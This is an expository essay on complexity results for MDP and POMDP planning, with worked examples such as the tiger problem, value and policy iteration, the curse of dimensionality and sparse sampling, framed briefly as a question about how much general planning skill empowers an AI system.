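# Complexity results for MDP and POMDP planning as limits on general goal-pursuit

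## Planning under uncertainty and what a hardness theorem says

Planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing actions when chance affects their results and the agent may not know exactly what situation it is in. In decision theory, the best plan is the one with the highest expected reward. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory an algorithm needs to find such a plan. Some of the more general versions of the problem very probably need more than polynomial time, and for others no algorithm exists.

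One might conclude from those results that general decision theory gives an agent little power unless it also has a good model of its environment and good heuristics. A heuristic is an estimate of how good a state or an action is, which an agent uses to decide what to search first and what to skip. This conclusion does not distinguish between three possible bottlenecks. The agent may have an accurate model but be unable to finish the calculation, it may lack accurate probabilities for its particular environment, or it may lack a good heuristic.

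Planners can fall short for different reasons. The rules of chess completely describe what each move does to the board, so a program that knows the rules and plays badly mostly lacks computation or heuristics. A negotiator facing a stranger may have only a few options and plenty of time to consider them, but no reliable idea of how the stranger will react.

Whether the claim holds matters to AI safety researchers, some of whom worry that a system with a general ability to plan could apply it to almost any goal, including one its makers never intended. If the claim is true, a system that knows planning theory thoroughly but knows little about people or the world gains little power from the theory, so researchers should monitor its knowledge of the world. If the claim is false, skill at planning is dangerous even without that knowledge.

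### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four components: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) giving the expected immediate reward. The agent always sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the chosen action.

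A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Comparing policies requires a horizon, the number of steps over which reward counts. With a finite horizon, the agent maximizes total expected reward over the remaining steps, and the best action in a given state can change as the end approaches. With an infinite horizon, the total might never converge, so planners usually apply a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of reward at each further step. At γ = 0.95, a reward fifty steps away counts about 8% as much as an immediate one. Another interpretation of γ is the probability that the process continues after each step. With discounting over an infinite horizon, the agent faces the same problem each time it returns to a state, and the operations researcher Ronald Howard proved that one unchanging policy is then optimal from every starting state.

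The Bellman equation characterizes that policy. Write V(s) for the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and acts optimally from then on. Then, for every state s,

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) }

The value of a state, V, is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. This gives one equation per state, and together the equations have exactly one solution. An agent that knew V would only have to look one step ahead, because V already accounts for all later rewards. A heuristic is often a guess at V, and a good guess can replace much of the looking ahead.

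### Hidden states and beliefs

Most agents do not observe the state directly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where some corridors look like corners. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but still allow some chance that it is on the fifth. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this uncertainty by adding a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes the POMDP as "possibly the most general representation" for planning by a single agent under uncertainty. Because POMDPs are so general, hardness results for them bear on a claim about decision theory as a whole.

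When the state is hidden, a policy has to give an action for each history of actions and observations. Histories are unwieldy, but the agent can compress them into a belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

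A robot moves along a row of four squares. The third from the west is the goal and the only one that looks different. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The robot starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square. Its belief in the four squares, from west to east, is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, its belief in the last square rises to 0.74.

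A correct belief state contains all the information in the history that matters for future reward. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it unchanged. Gathering information needs no separate theory, because looking and asking are actions like any other, worth taking when the better belief adds more expected reward than the delay loses. But the beliefs form a continuum, so there is no longer a finite list of equations to solve.

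### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores +10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, for a score of −1, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

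At first, the tiger is behind each door with probability 0.5, so opening either door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to 0.85, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second sound on the left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and the expected reward to about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5, because it depends only on the difference between the number of sounds heard on each side.

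The optimal policy depends on the horizon. An agent with one decision left should open a door only if its belief exceeds 0.90, the point at which the expected reward of opening exceeds the −1 for listening. An agent with exactly two decisions left can do no better than listen first, however sure it is, because opening a door would reset the tiger and leave the agent with no information about its location for the last decision. Over an infinite horizon with discounting, the optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the expected reward of opening a door to about 9.4, but it takes 4.2 listens on average instead of 2.7, and the average reward per step falls from about 1.08 to 0.98.

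Even this small problem shows how the three possible bottlenecks differ. One is the agent's model. Suppose listening is right only 65% of the time but the agent assumes 85%. It computes its policy perfectly, waits for a lead of two, and opens a door, calculating an expected value of +6.7. The probability that it chose correctly is actually about 0.78, so the expected value is −14.7. Kaelbling and colleagues show that with the correct figure in the model, the optimal policy is to wait for a lead of five. More computing power would not have led the agent to that policy, because the error was in its model.

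Computation is no obstacle here, but it would become one for longer plans because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. A complete two-step plan specifies a first action and a second action for each of the two possible sounds, which makes 27 plans. There are more than 14 million four-step plans. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are ever needed, whatever the agent believes at the start. An agent that knew in advance which plans to ignore could avoid nearly all of the work, and heuristics are meant to provide that kind of knowledge.

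### What a hardness theorem rules out

Kaelbling and colleagues state the planning problem as finding the best behavior "given a complete and correct model" of the world and its rewards. Because the model is part of the input, hardness theorems about planning describe how hard it is to compute with a model and don't address how an agent could get one. Getting a model may be just as serious a problem. Cassandra, writing about the same line of work, warns that it may be impossible to specify the dynamics fully for some domains.

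Complexity theorists work mostly with yes-or-no questions. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues turn planning into one in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by asking whether some policy earns an expected reward of at least a given threshold K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

The main tool is the reduction, a fast procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then yield one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody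 knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, meaning that a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all.

To prove that planning is hard, a theorist takes a problem already known to be hard, such as deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and encodes it in an artificial environment. The theorist chooses the states, probabilities and rewards so that a policy can reach the threshold only if the formula has a solution. A planner that worked quickly in every environment could then be used to solve every formula quickly. The proof needs only these contrived environments and does not show how often similar ones occur elsewhere.

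The main hardness theorems about MDPs and POMDPs are worst-case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but many instances, perhaps nearly all that arise in practice, may still be easy. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, under which fast algorithms fail on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, since a code that is only occasionally hard to break is useless. The MDP and POMDP theorems also describe how the computation required grows with the size of the instance, so they don't limit how quickly an agent can solve one particular problem of fixed size.

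A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. No such algorithm exists for an undecidable problem, so faster hardware doesn't help. Small changes in the rules can move a problem from one category to another. Asking whether a player can reach a given level in *Super Mario Brothers* is NP-complete, according to Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book...* (2026), and other versions of the question are PSPACE-complete or undecidable. Children still finish the game because its designers made levels that people can finish. Undecidability also rules out only an algorithm that works on every instance, and an algorithm may still settle a great many of them.

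### The classes and what separates them

Five complexity classes cover most planning problems. In the table, *n* is the length of the input, and "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of *n*.

| Class | What it takes to solve a problem in the class |
|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time |
| NP | Polynomial time, for an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time |
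| EXP | Exponential time, at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in *n* |
| NEXP | Exponential time, for the same imaginary machine |

Each class contains the one above it. NP lies inside PSPACE because an ordinary computer can try every guess an NP machine could make, one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, so it must either halt within exponential time or repeat itself forever.

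EXP contains P and is provably larger. The proof descends from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which first defined classes of problems by running time and, as Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026) notes, gave the field its name. The proof uses diagonalization. An exponential-time algorithm can take any polynomial-time program, run it on its own text and return the opposite answer. This defines a problem in EXP that every polynomial-time program gets wrong on at least one input. NEXP contains EXP, so it is also larger than P.

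At least one step from P to EXP is therefore a strict increase, but nobody has proved which. Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP, P from PSPACE, and EXP from NEXP, but all three remain conjectures.

How much a hardness theorem establishes about planning depends on whether the complexity classes involved are known to differ. Planning in a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so it is intractable only if P and PSPACE differ. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning is NEXP-hard when two cooperating agents share control and each receives its own observations, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. P and NEXP are known to differ, so the two-agent problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals PSPACE.

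### The position in December 2026

P versus NP is still open, although AI systems have settled many other problems over the past year. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, and Fortnow commented in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

The closest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. The determinant of a matrix is a sum of products with alternating signs, and it takes only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to compute. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)) of these operations, a lower bound that grows faster than any polynomial but slower than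 an exponential.

Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) why the result does not carry over to P versus NP. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so a task that is too hard for algebraic circuits might still be easy for a program. In addition, the result's closest Boolean counterpart concerns counting solutions, whereas P versus NP concerns whether a solution exists. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof that P differs from NP, whether from a person or a machine.

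Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is less sure about the timing and allows that a proof could come within weeks. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% in October, when the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about satisfiability, was refuted. The November proofs raised it to 96%.

Such beliefs warrant some caution, because several were refuted in 2026. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an unpublished note, about two years old and by then outdated, defending hardness conjectures that were widely accepted when it was written. One was that no algorithm can find three numbers that sum to zero in a list of *n* numbers in time substantially below *n*². The note also gives a reason to treat P versus NP differently. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for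 every problem in NP, while a faster algorithm for the three-number problem would not have such wide consequences.

P versus PSPACE is also open, and no proof in either direction had appeared by early December 2026. The best recent progress is the proof in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) that any computation taking t steps on a standard model of a computer can run in about √(t log t) memory. The previous bound, t / log t, had stood for fifty years. The new bound implies that some problems solvable in linear memory need nearly quadratic time. Aaronson (2025), in *Ryan Williams strikes again*, points out that P ≠ PSPACE would follow if the argument could be applied recursively to push the exponent higher and higher, but nobody has found a way to do that.

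The hardness of POMDP planning depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, which is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP. PSPACE contains NP, so P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, but P could differ from PSPACE even if P = NP. Anyone who gives P ≠ NP a 96% chance should give P ≠ PSPACE at least that much.

Even if true, neither conjecture would imply that the problems an agent actually meets are hard. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers and neural networks that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Conversely, P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

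## Fully observed problems and the growth in the number of states

If an agent always sees the current state and has its whole model as a table with an entry for every state and action, it can compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the table. But a problem that takes half a page to describe can have more states than any computer could list.

### Planning from a table

A factory machine is either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 a day and has a 10% chance of being worn the next day. A worn machine earns 4 a day and stays worn, unless the owner spends a day repairing it, which costs 5 and makes it good again. The discount factor is 0.9.

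Value iteration starts from a guess at V, usually 0 in every state, and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get a better one. After one sweep, the values are 10 for a good machine and 4 for a worn one. After two sweeps, they are 18.5 and 7.6. The two pairs are the correct values for an owner with one day left and two days left, respectively, who does best to leave a worn machine running. In the third sweep, repairing a worn machine becomes the better choice, with a value of 11.6 against 10.8 for leaving it running, and it remains better in every later sweep. The values keep rising toward their limits of 87.6 and 73.9.

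With N states and M actions, a sweep takes about N²M multiplications, because for each state and action the planner averages over all possible next states. For 1,000 states and 10 actions that is ten million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor γ. If a guess is off by at most e in every state, the next guess is off by at most γe, because averaging cannot increase the largest error and discounting multiplies it by γ. Reducing the error from e to ε therefore takes about ln(e/ε)/(1 − γ) sweeps. For the machine, about 90 sweeps guarantee values within 0.01 of the true ones, although three were enough to find the right policy.

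With a finite horizon of H steps, a planner can work backward from the end, one sweep per step. For discounted problems, *Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems* (Tseng, 1990) gives a faster method for finding an approximate answer. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of H, so a horizon of a million steps takes about twice as long as a horizon of a thousand.

Policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960, starts from a complete policy. The planner computes the value of following that policy forever by solving N linear equations in N unknowns, which takes about N³ steps by ordinary elimination. It then changes the action in every state where another action looks better given those values. If the starting policy is never to repair, a good machine is worth 71.6 and a worn one 40. Repairing a worn machine would be worth −5 + 0.9 × 71.6, or 59.4, so the planner changes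 the policy to repair worn machines. The new values are 87.6 and 73.9, no further change helps, and the planner stops with the exact answer.

The remaining standard method is linear programming, which minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. The planner replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with one inequality for each state and action,

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

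and minimizes the sum of the values. Any V that satisfies all the inequalities is at least as high as the true value in every state, so the lowest such V is the true value. The machine gives a program with two unknowns and three inequalities. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, trace this formulation to 1963. It gave a polynomial-time algorithm once Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time.

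All of this assumes that the table is correct, but a table with 1,000 states and 10 actions contains ten million transition probabilities. Asadi and colleagues consider a planner that knows each probability only to within some margin and seeks the policy with the best worst-case performance. They prove that a version of policy iteration finds this policy in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed and the errors for different states and actions are independent of one another. The policy guards only against errors within the margin, which somebody still has to specify.

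### Parallel computers

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning in a fully observed MDP is P-complete, whether the horizon is finite or infinite and whether the agent maximizes discounted or average reward. If any P-complete problem had a very fast parallel algorithm, every problem in P would have one. "Very fast" means that the time grows like a power of the logarithm of the input length, given a polynomial number of processors. Most theorists believe that some problems in P have no such algorithm, because their steps depend on one another and must happen in order. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning becomes PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden, which a later section covers.

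Evaluating a logical circuit is the standard example of such a problem, and it can be encoded as an MDP. The circuit consists of AND and OR gates that feed into one another, with fixed true and false inputs at the bottom. Each gate becomes a state, and the agent starts at the output gate. At an OR gate the agent chooses which of the two inputs to move to, and at an AND gate the input is chosen by a coin flip. Reaching a true input gives a reward of 1, and reaching a false one gives 0. The agent can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the circuit's output is true, so a very fast parallel algorithm for planning could also be used to evaluate circuits very fast in parallel.

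The argument fails without the coin flips. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that deterministic MDPs have very fast parallel algorithms. One approach is to compute the best two-step routes between all pairs of states in parallel, join these into the best four-step routes, and keep doubling, so that ten rounds cover more than a thousand steps. This doesn't work when outcomes are random, because the best continuation depends on where the agent lands.

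In practice, planning can be parallelized more than the theorem may suggest. Each sweep of value iteration can be divided among processors, one for each state, and only the sweeps must run in order. With a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.95, a planner needs a hundred or a few hundred sweeps. The limit on parallel computation therefore concerns exact answers and very long horizons.

### How the number of steps depends on the discount factor

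The ellipsoid method needs more steps when the probabilities and rewards have more digits, even if the numbers of states and actions stay the same. Strongly polynomial algorithms avoid this. Asadi and colleagues' definition requires that the number of arithmetic operations stay below some polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, whatever the coefficients are, and that the numbers produced during the calculation not become too long. Without the limit on length, an algorithm could meet the first condition while calculating with enormous numbers. For example, squaring the number 2 fifty times takes only fifty multiplications but produces a number about 10¹⁵ bits long.

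In an MDP, the discount factor γ is the coefficient that can make value iteration slow. A γ of 0.999999 takes only six decimal digits to write, but 1/(1 − γ) is then a million, and value iteration needs millions of sweeps. Each additional 9 multiplies the number of sweeps by about ten, so value iteration is not a polynomial-time algorithm when the discount factor is part of the input.

Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for any fixed discount factor. The bound gets worse as the discount factor approaches 1, and others showed that Howard's method cannot entirely avoid this. In 2010, John Fearnley constructed MDPs on which Howard's method takes exponentially many rounds to maximize average reward, and Romain Hollanders and colleagues did the same for discounted reward in 2012. Those examples rely on random transitions. For deterministic MDPs, the number of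 rounds in the worst known cases grew only with the square of the number of states, and it remained possible that Howard's method was always fast on them.

*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, September 2026) ruled that out. It constructs deterministic MDPs with at most two actions per state that work as binary counters. A policy's actions in certain groups of states represent the bits of a number. Changing the lowest 0 to a 1 gains the agent more reward than it loses when all the lower bits return to 0. From the right starting policy, each increment therefore improves on the policy before it, and policy iteration steps through the binary numbers in order. A 30-bit counter needs 3,549 states and has more than a billion settings.

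A realistic agent would not run into this, because the discount factor in the 30-bit example differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²¹³⁶. An agent with that discount factor values a reward now almost the same as a reward after more steps than there are atoms in the universe. At an ordinary discount factor, Ye's earlier bound applies and policy iteration is fast.

The planning problem itself is not the cause either. When George Dantzig's rule for choosing steps in linear programming is applied to an MDP, it changes the action only in the state with the largest improvement, then recomputes all the values before the next change. Ian Post and Ye proved in 2015 that this rule is strongly polynomial on every deterministic discounted MDP, whatever the discount factor. Howard's method changes every state at once, assuming for each that the rest of the policy stays the same, so the changes can work against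 one another. Zhong and Ye call the difference between the two methods a "price" of algorithmic anarchy.

For MDPs that involve chance, the case of an arbitrary discount factor was connected to the larger question of whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Stephen Smale put that question on a 1998 list of the most prominent problems for the new century. On 20 October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still described it as open. On 24 November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

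We can infer that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would also make discounted planning from a table strongly polynomial, with no condition on the discount factor. The linear program for an MDP has N unknowns and NM inequalities, and the discount factor appears only in the coefficients. The number of steps a strongly polynomial algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the coefficients have. A planner could therefore solve any MDP with a rational discount factor below 1 exactly, in a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on N and M.

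On the same day OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A linear program's inequalities enclose a many-sided solid, and the conjecture was that a short path along its edges always connects any two corners. Huiberts points out that a simplex method that only moves along edges from corner to corner therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every linear program. MDPs do not have this obstacle. In the dual form of their linear program, each corner corresponds to a policy and each edge to a change of action in one state, so a path of at most N edges connects any policy to an optimal one, and the difficulty is in finding that path.

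*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games in which both players see everything. So an agent can plan efficiently even against an opponent who wants it to fail, as long as the game is small enough to write out state by state.

These results probably won't change much in practice, since planners rarely need exact answers or discount factors with hundreds of digits. Asadi and colleagues note that value iteration already gives values within any fixed margin, and that exact solutions matter mainly when a planner has to guarantee a high fraction of the optimal value. But the results do rule out optimization as the source of difficulty for an agent that sees the state and has an accurate table. If such an agent still plans badly, the table may be too big.

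### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a warehouse stocks ten products, with 0 to 99 units of each. Each evening the manager decides how much of each product to order, and the next day's demand is random. The state is the list of ten stock levels, so there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states. A computer that updated 10¹² states a second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, for one sweep of value iteration. At a discount factor of 0.95, a good approximation takes a hundred or more sweeps, so the computation would take centuries. Storing an eight-byte value for each state would take 800 million terabytes.

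Even this estimate is optimistic, because updating each state requires comparing all possible orders and averaging over all possible demands. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem that Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called the curse of dimensionality. Faster hardware helps little. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only one more product in the same time. On the original computer, adding an eleventh product would make one sweep take more than three hundred years.

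*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) similarly describes MDPs as efficiently solvable in theory but hard in practice when they are large. Both are true because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input. If the input is a table with 10²⁰ rows, an algorithm that takes 10²⁰ steps counts as fast. But a manager would describe the warehouse by giving each product's price, storage cost and distribution of demand, which fits on a page. Measured against the length of that page, the same algorithm takes exponential time.

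No algorithm can quickly solve every such problem by working directly from the short description. For an MDP described by variables and rules for how they change, deciding whether some policy reaches a given reward is EXP-complete if the horizon can be exponentially long. Exponential time is enough, because a planner can write out the full table and solve it. The earlier example of an agent walking through a circuit with the help of coin flips shows why it is also necessary. A few hundred binary variables can number the gates of a circuit far too large to write down, and a short rule can specify which gates feed into which. A planner that was fast on every short description could evaluate all such circuits quickly, and doing that is as hard as any problem in EXP.

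Since P and EXP are known to differ, this hardness does not depend on any conjecture. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) shows that, with a sufficiently compact description, computing the optimal policy for a finite horizon also provably takes more than polynomial time. If the horizon is only polynomial in the length of the description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and its hardness again depends on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ. The problems in the group's earlier *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997) range from ones that parallelize well to ones complete for exponential space, depending on the type of policy and description.

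### Continuous states

Many physical quantities, such as positions and temperatures, vary continuously, so a finite table cannot list every state. The usual remedy is to lay a grid over the possible states and treat each cell as one state. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

In their setting, a state is a point in a d-dimensional cube and an action is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The planner can learn about the model only through queries, each of which returns the immediate cost and the transition probability for a particular state, action and next state. It is also given a fixed limit on how fast costs and probabilities change. To compute the value function to within ε, the planner needs a number of queries that grows like 1/ε^(2d+k), and still faster as the discount factor approaches 1. The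 exponent is the number of coordinates in a query, with d for the state, d for the next state and k for the action. For a vehicle with three coordinates of position, three of velocity and a three-dimensional action, the exponent is 15, so one more decimal digit of accuracy takes 10¹⁵ times as many queries.

In the proof, an adversary changes the problem in a way the planner cannot detect. In the original problem, every next state is equally likely and the cost depends only on the first coordinate of the state. The proof divides all combinations of state, action and next state into small cells. A planner that makes too few queries leaves many of these cells unexamined. The adversary changes only the unexamined cells, making transitions to low-cost states slightly more likely and transitions to high-cost states slightly less likely. Every query the planner made has the same answer in both problems,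 so the planner must return the same result for both. The true values differ by more than 2ε, so that result is off by more than ε for at least one of the problems.

This argument limits what a planner can learn about its environment, however fast it computes, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP or any similar conjecture. The lower bound may not apply to a planner that knows more about the problem than that it is smooth, because such a planner may need far fewer questions. For example, if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, a standard procedure computes the optimal policy, and its running time per step grows roughly as the cube of the number of dimensions.

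The original paper added that the same bounds would readily carry over to finding a near-optimal policy. Much later, in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) retracted their short argument for this, though they still thought the claim was most likely true. Finding a good policy can take less computation than finding accurate values. In the factory machine example, the policy was right after three sweeps, long before the values were accurate.

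### What random sampling can do

John Rust argued in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (1997) that randomization makes some continuous problems tractable. His algorithm draws states at random rather than from a regular grid and runs value iteration on those states alone, weighting each by the probability of a transition to it. The error of a random average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, whatever the number of dimensions. For a suitable class of problems, the computation required therefore grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

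Rust's conditions exclude many problems. The list of actions must be finite, because searching a continuous space of actions can itself take exponential time. The transition probabilities must also be smooth, and the limit on how fast they change must not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The warehouse example shows how strict this smoothness requirement is. Tomorrow's stock of a product usually lies close to today's, say within a range of ten levels out of a hundred. A state drawn at random falls into that range for all ten products with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so the planner would have to draw about ten billion states to find one plausible successor. Robert Bray showed in 2022 that Rust's conditions force nearly all of the state variables to behave almost like independent, uniformly random numbers, which leaves little for a planner to control.

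Drawing next states from the model, instead of from the whole space, avoids the wasted samples. The next section covers planners that use simulators, which do this but have a drawback of their own.

### How known structure shrinks the problem

Suppose that the ten products in the warehouse have nothing to do with one another. Demand for one does not affect demand for another, the manager orders each separately, and the total profit is the sum of the profits on each. The value of a state is then a sum as well:

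V(x₁, …, x₁₀) = V₁(x₁) + … + V₁₀(x₁₀)

Substituting this sum into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation splits the maximum over all combinations of orders into ten separate maximums, so each product has its own Bellman equation with 100 states. The planner computes 1,000 values instead of 10²⁰, and the answer is still exact. At 10¹² states a second, one sweep takes a nanosecond instead of three years.

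The planner has to know that the products are independent, and general decision theory does not supply that fact. It might come from a model that lists which variables affect which, or from somebody who knows the business. A planner that could only look up transition probabilities one at a time would have the same model in principle, but it would have to check an enormous number of entries to confirm the independence. How the agent's knowledge is organized can therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

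Knowledge about costs also helps. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that if every order carries a fixed charge, then under standard assumptions about the other costs, the best policy for a single product is to wait until stock falls below one level and then order enough to bring it up to another. A planner that uses this result needs to find only two numbers for each product. With 100 stock levels, there are fewer than 5,000 pairs to try.

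Products are seldom fully independent, and the savings shrink as the connections between them increase. If the ten products form five pairs, and customers buy one product in a pair when the other is out of stock, the planner needs five tables of 10,000 states each, or only 50,000 in all. If all ten have to share one delivery truck, every order affects every other and the sum is no longer exact. The planner can then charge each product a price for space on the truck, solve the ten small problems separately, and adjust the price until the orders fit on average. This gives an upper limit on profit and often a good, though not necessarily optimal, policy.

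## Planning with a simulator and a value estimate

A warehouse manager placing tonight's order needs the best order only for the current stock levels, not for all 10²⁰ possible combinations. Suppose the manager has a simulator, a program that returns a sampled next state and reward for any given state and action. A planner can then start from tonight's stock and look at a small sample of the possible futures. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that such a planner can choose a nearly optimal action in a time that does not depend on the number of states. However, the time grows exponentially with the horizon, and a heuristic can greatly affect how fast it grows.

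### Sparse sampling

The algorithm estimates the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. From the current state, the planner does the following:

1. For each action, call the simulator C times to get C sampled next states.
2. Estimate the value of each sampled state by repeating the whole procedure from there, with one step fewer to go. After H steps, stop and use 0 as the value.
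3. Average the C values for each action, multiply by the discount factor γ, and add the immediate reward. The result is the estimate of Q.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

With k actions and C samples per action, each state leads to kC sampled states, so planning to depth H takes about (kC)ᴴ calls to the simulator. With two actions, ten samples per action and a depth of 20, that is about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, calls. At 10¹² calls a second, they would take more than three million years.

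The number of states doesn't matter because the planner needs only the average value of the next state, not the probability of each possible one. As in Rust's algorithm, the accuracy of that average depends on the number of samples, whether there are ten possible next states or 10²⁰. Discounting also shrinks errors as they pass up the tree, as in value iteration. If sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, and Vₘₐₓ is the highest possible value, the estimates at the top are off by at most λ/(1 − γ) + γᴴVₘₐₓ. The second term is the error from stopping after H steps.

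The formal guarantee requires far more than ten samples. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 10. If the planner may lose at most 1, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, or roughly 10⁸⁷² simulator calls in total. A practical planner would use far fewer samples and give up the guarantee.

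Sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, can reduce the running time to its square root. If actions have deterministic results, one sample per action is enough, and the example needs only about two million calls.

The planner can also replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimates of value. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 20 steps and using zeros causes an error of up to 12% of Vₘₐₓ. If the estimates are never off by more than 20% of Vₘₐₓ, the planner achieves the same accuracy in five steps, because 0.9⁵ × 20% is also about 12%. The number of simulator calls falls from 10²⁶ to about 3.4 million. A poor value estimate can therefore make an impractical calculation feasible, provided that its error is limited in every state the planner reaches.

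### Finding one sequence of 50 choices

Without such help, no planner can avoid exponential growth on every problem. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which each state has two actions and only one of the final states has a reward. If the tree is 50 steps deep, a planner that guesses complete action sequences at random needs 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, tries on average. Never repeating a failed sequence only halves that number. A more sophisticated planner would do no better, because each failure rules out only the sequence that was tried.

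If the planner has a guide that picks the right action with 90% probability at each step, independently of the other steps, the guide gets all 50 steps right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The planner then needs about 200 tries on average.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 60% | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 75% | 1.8 million |
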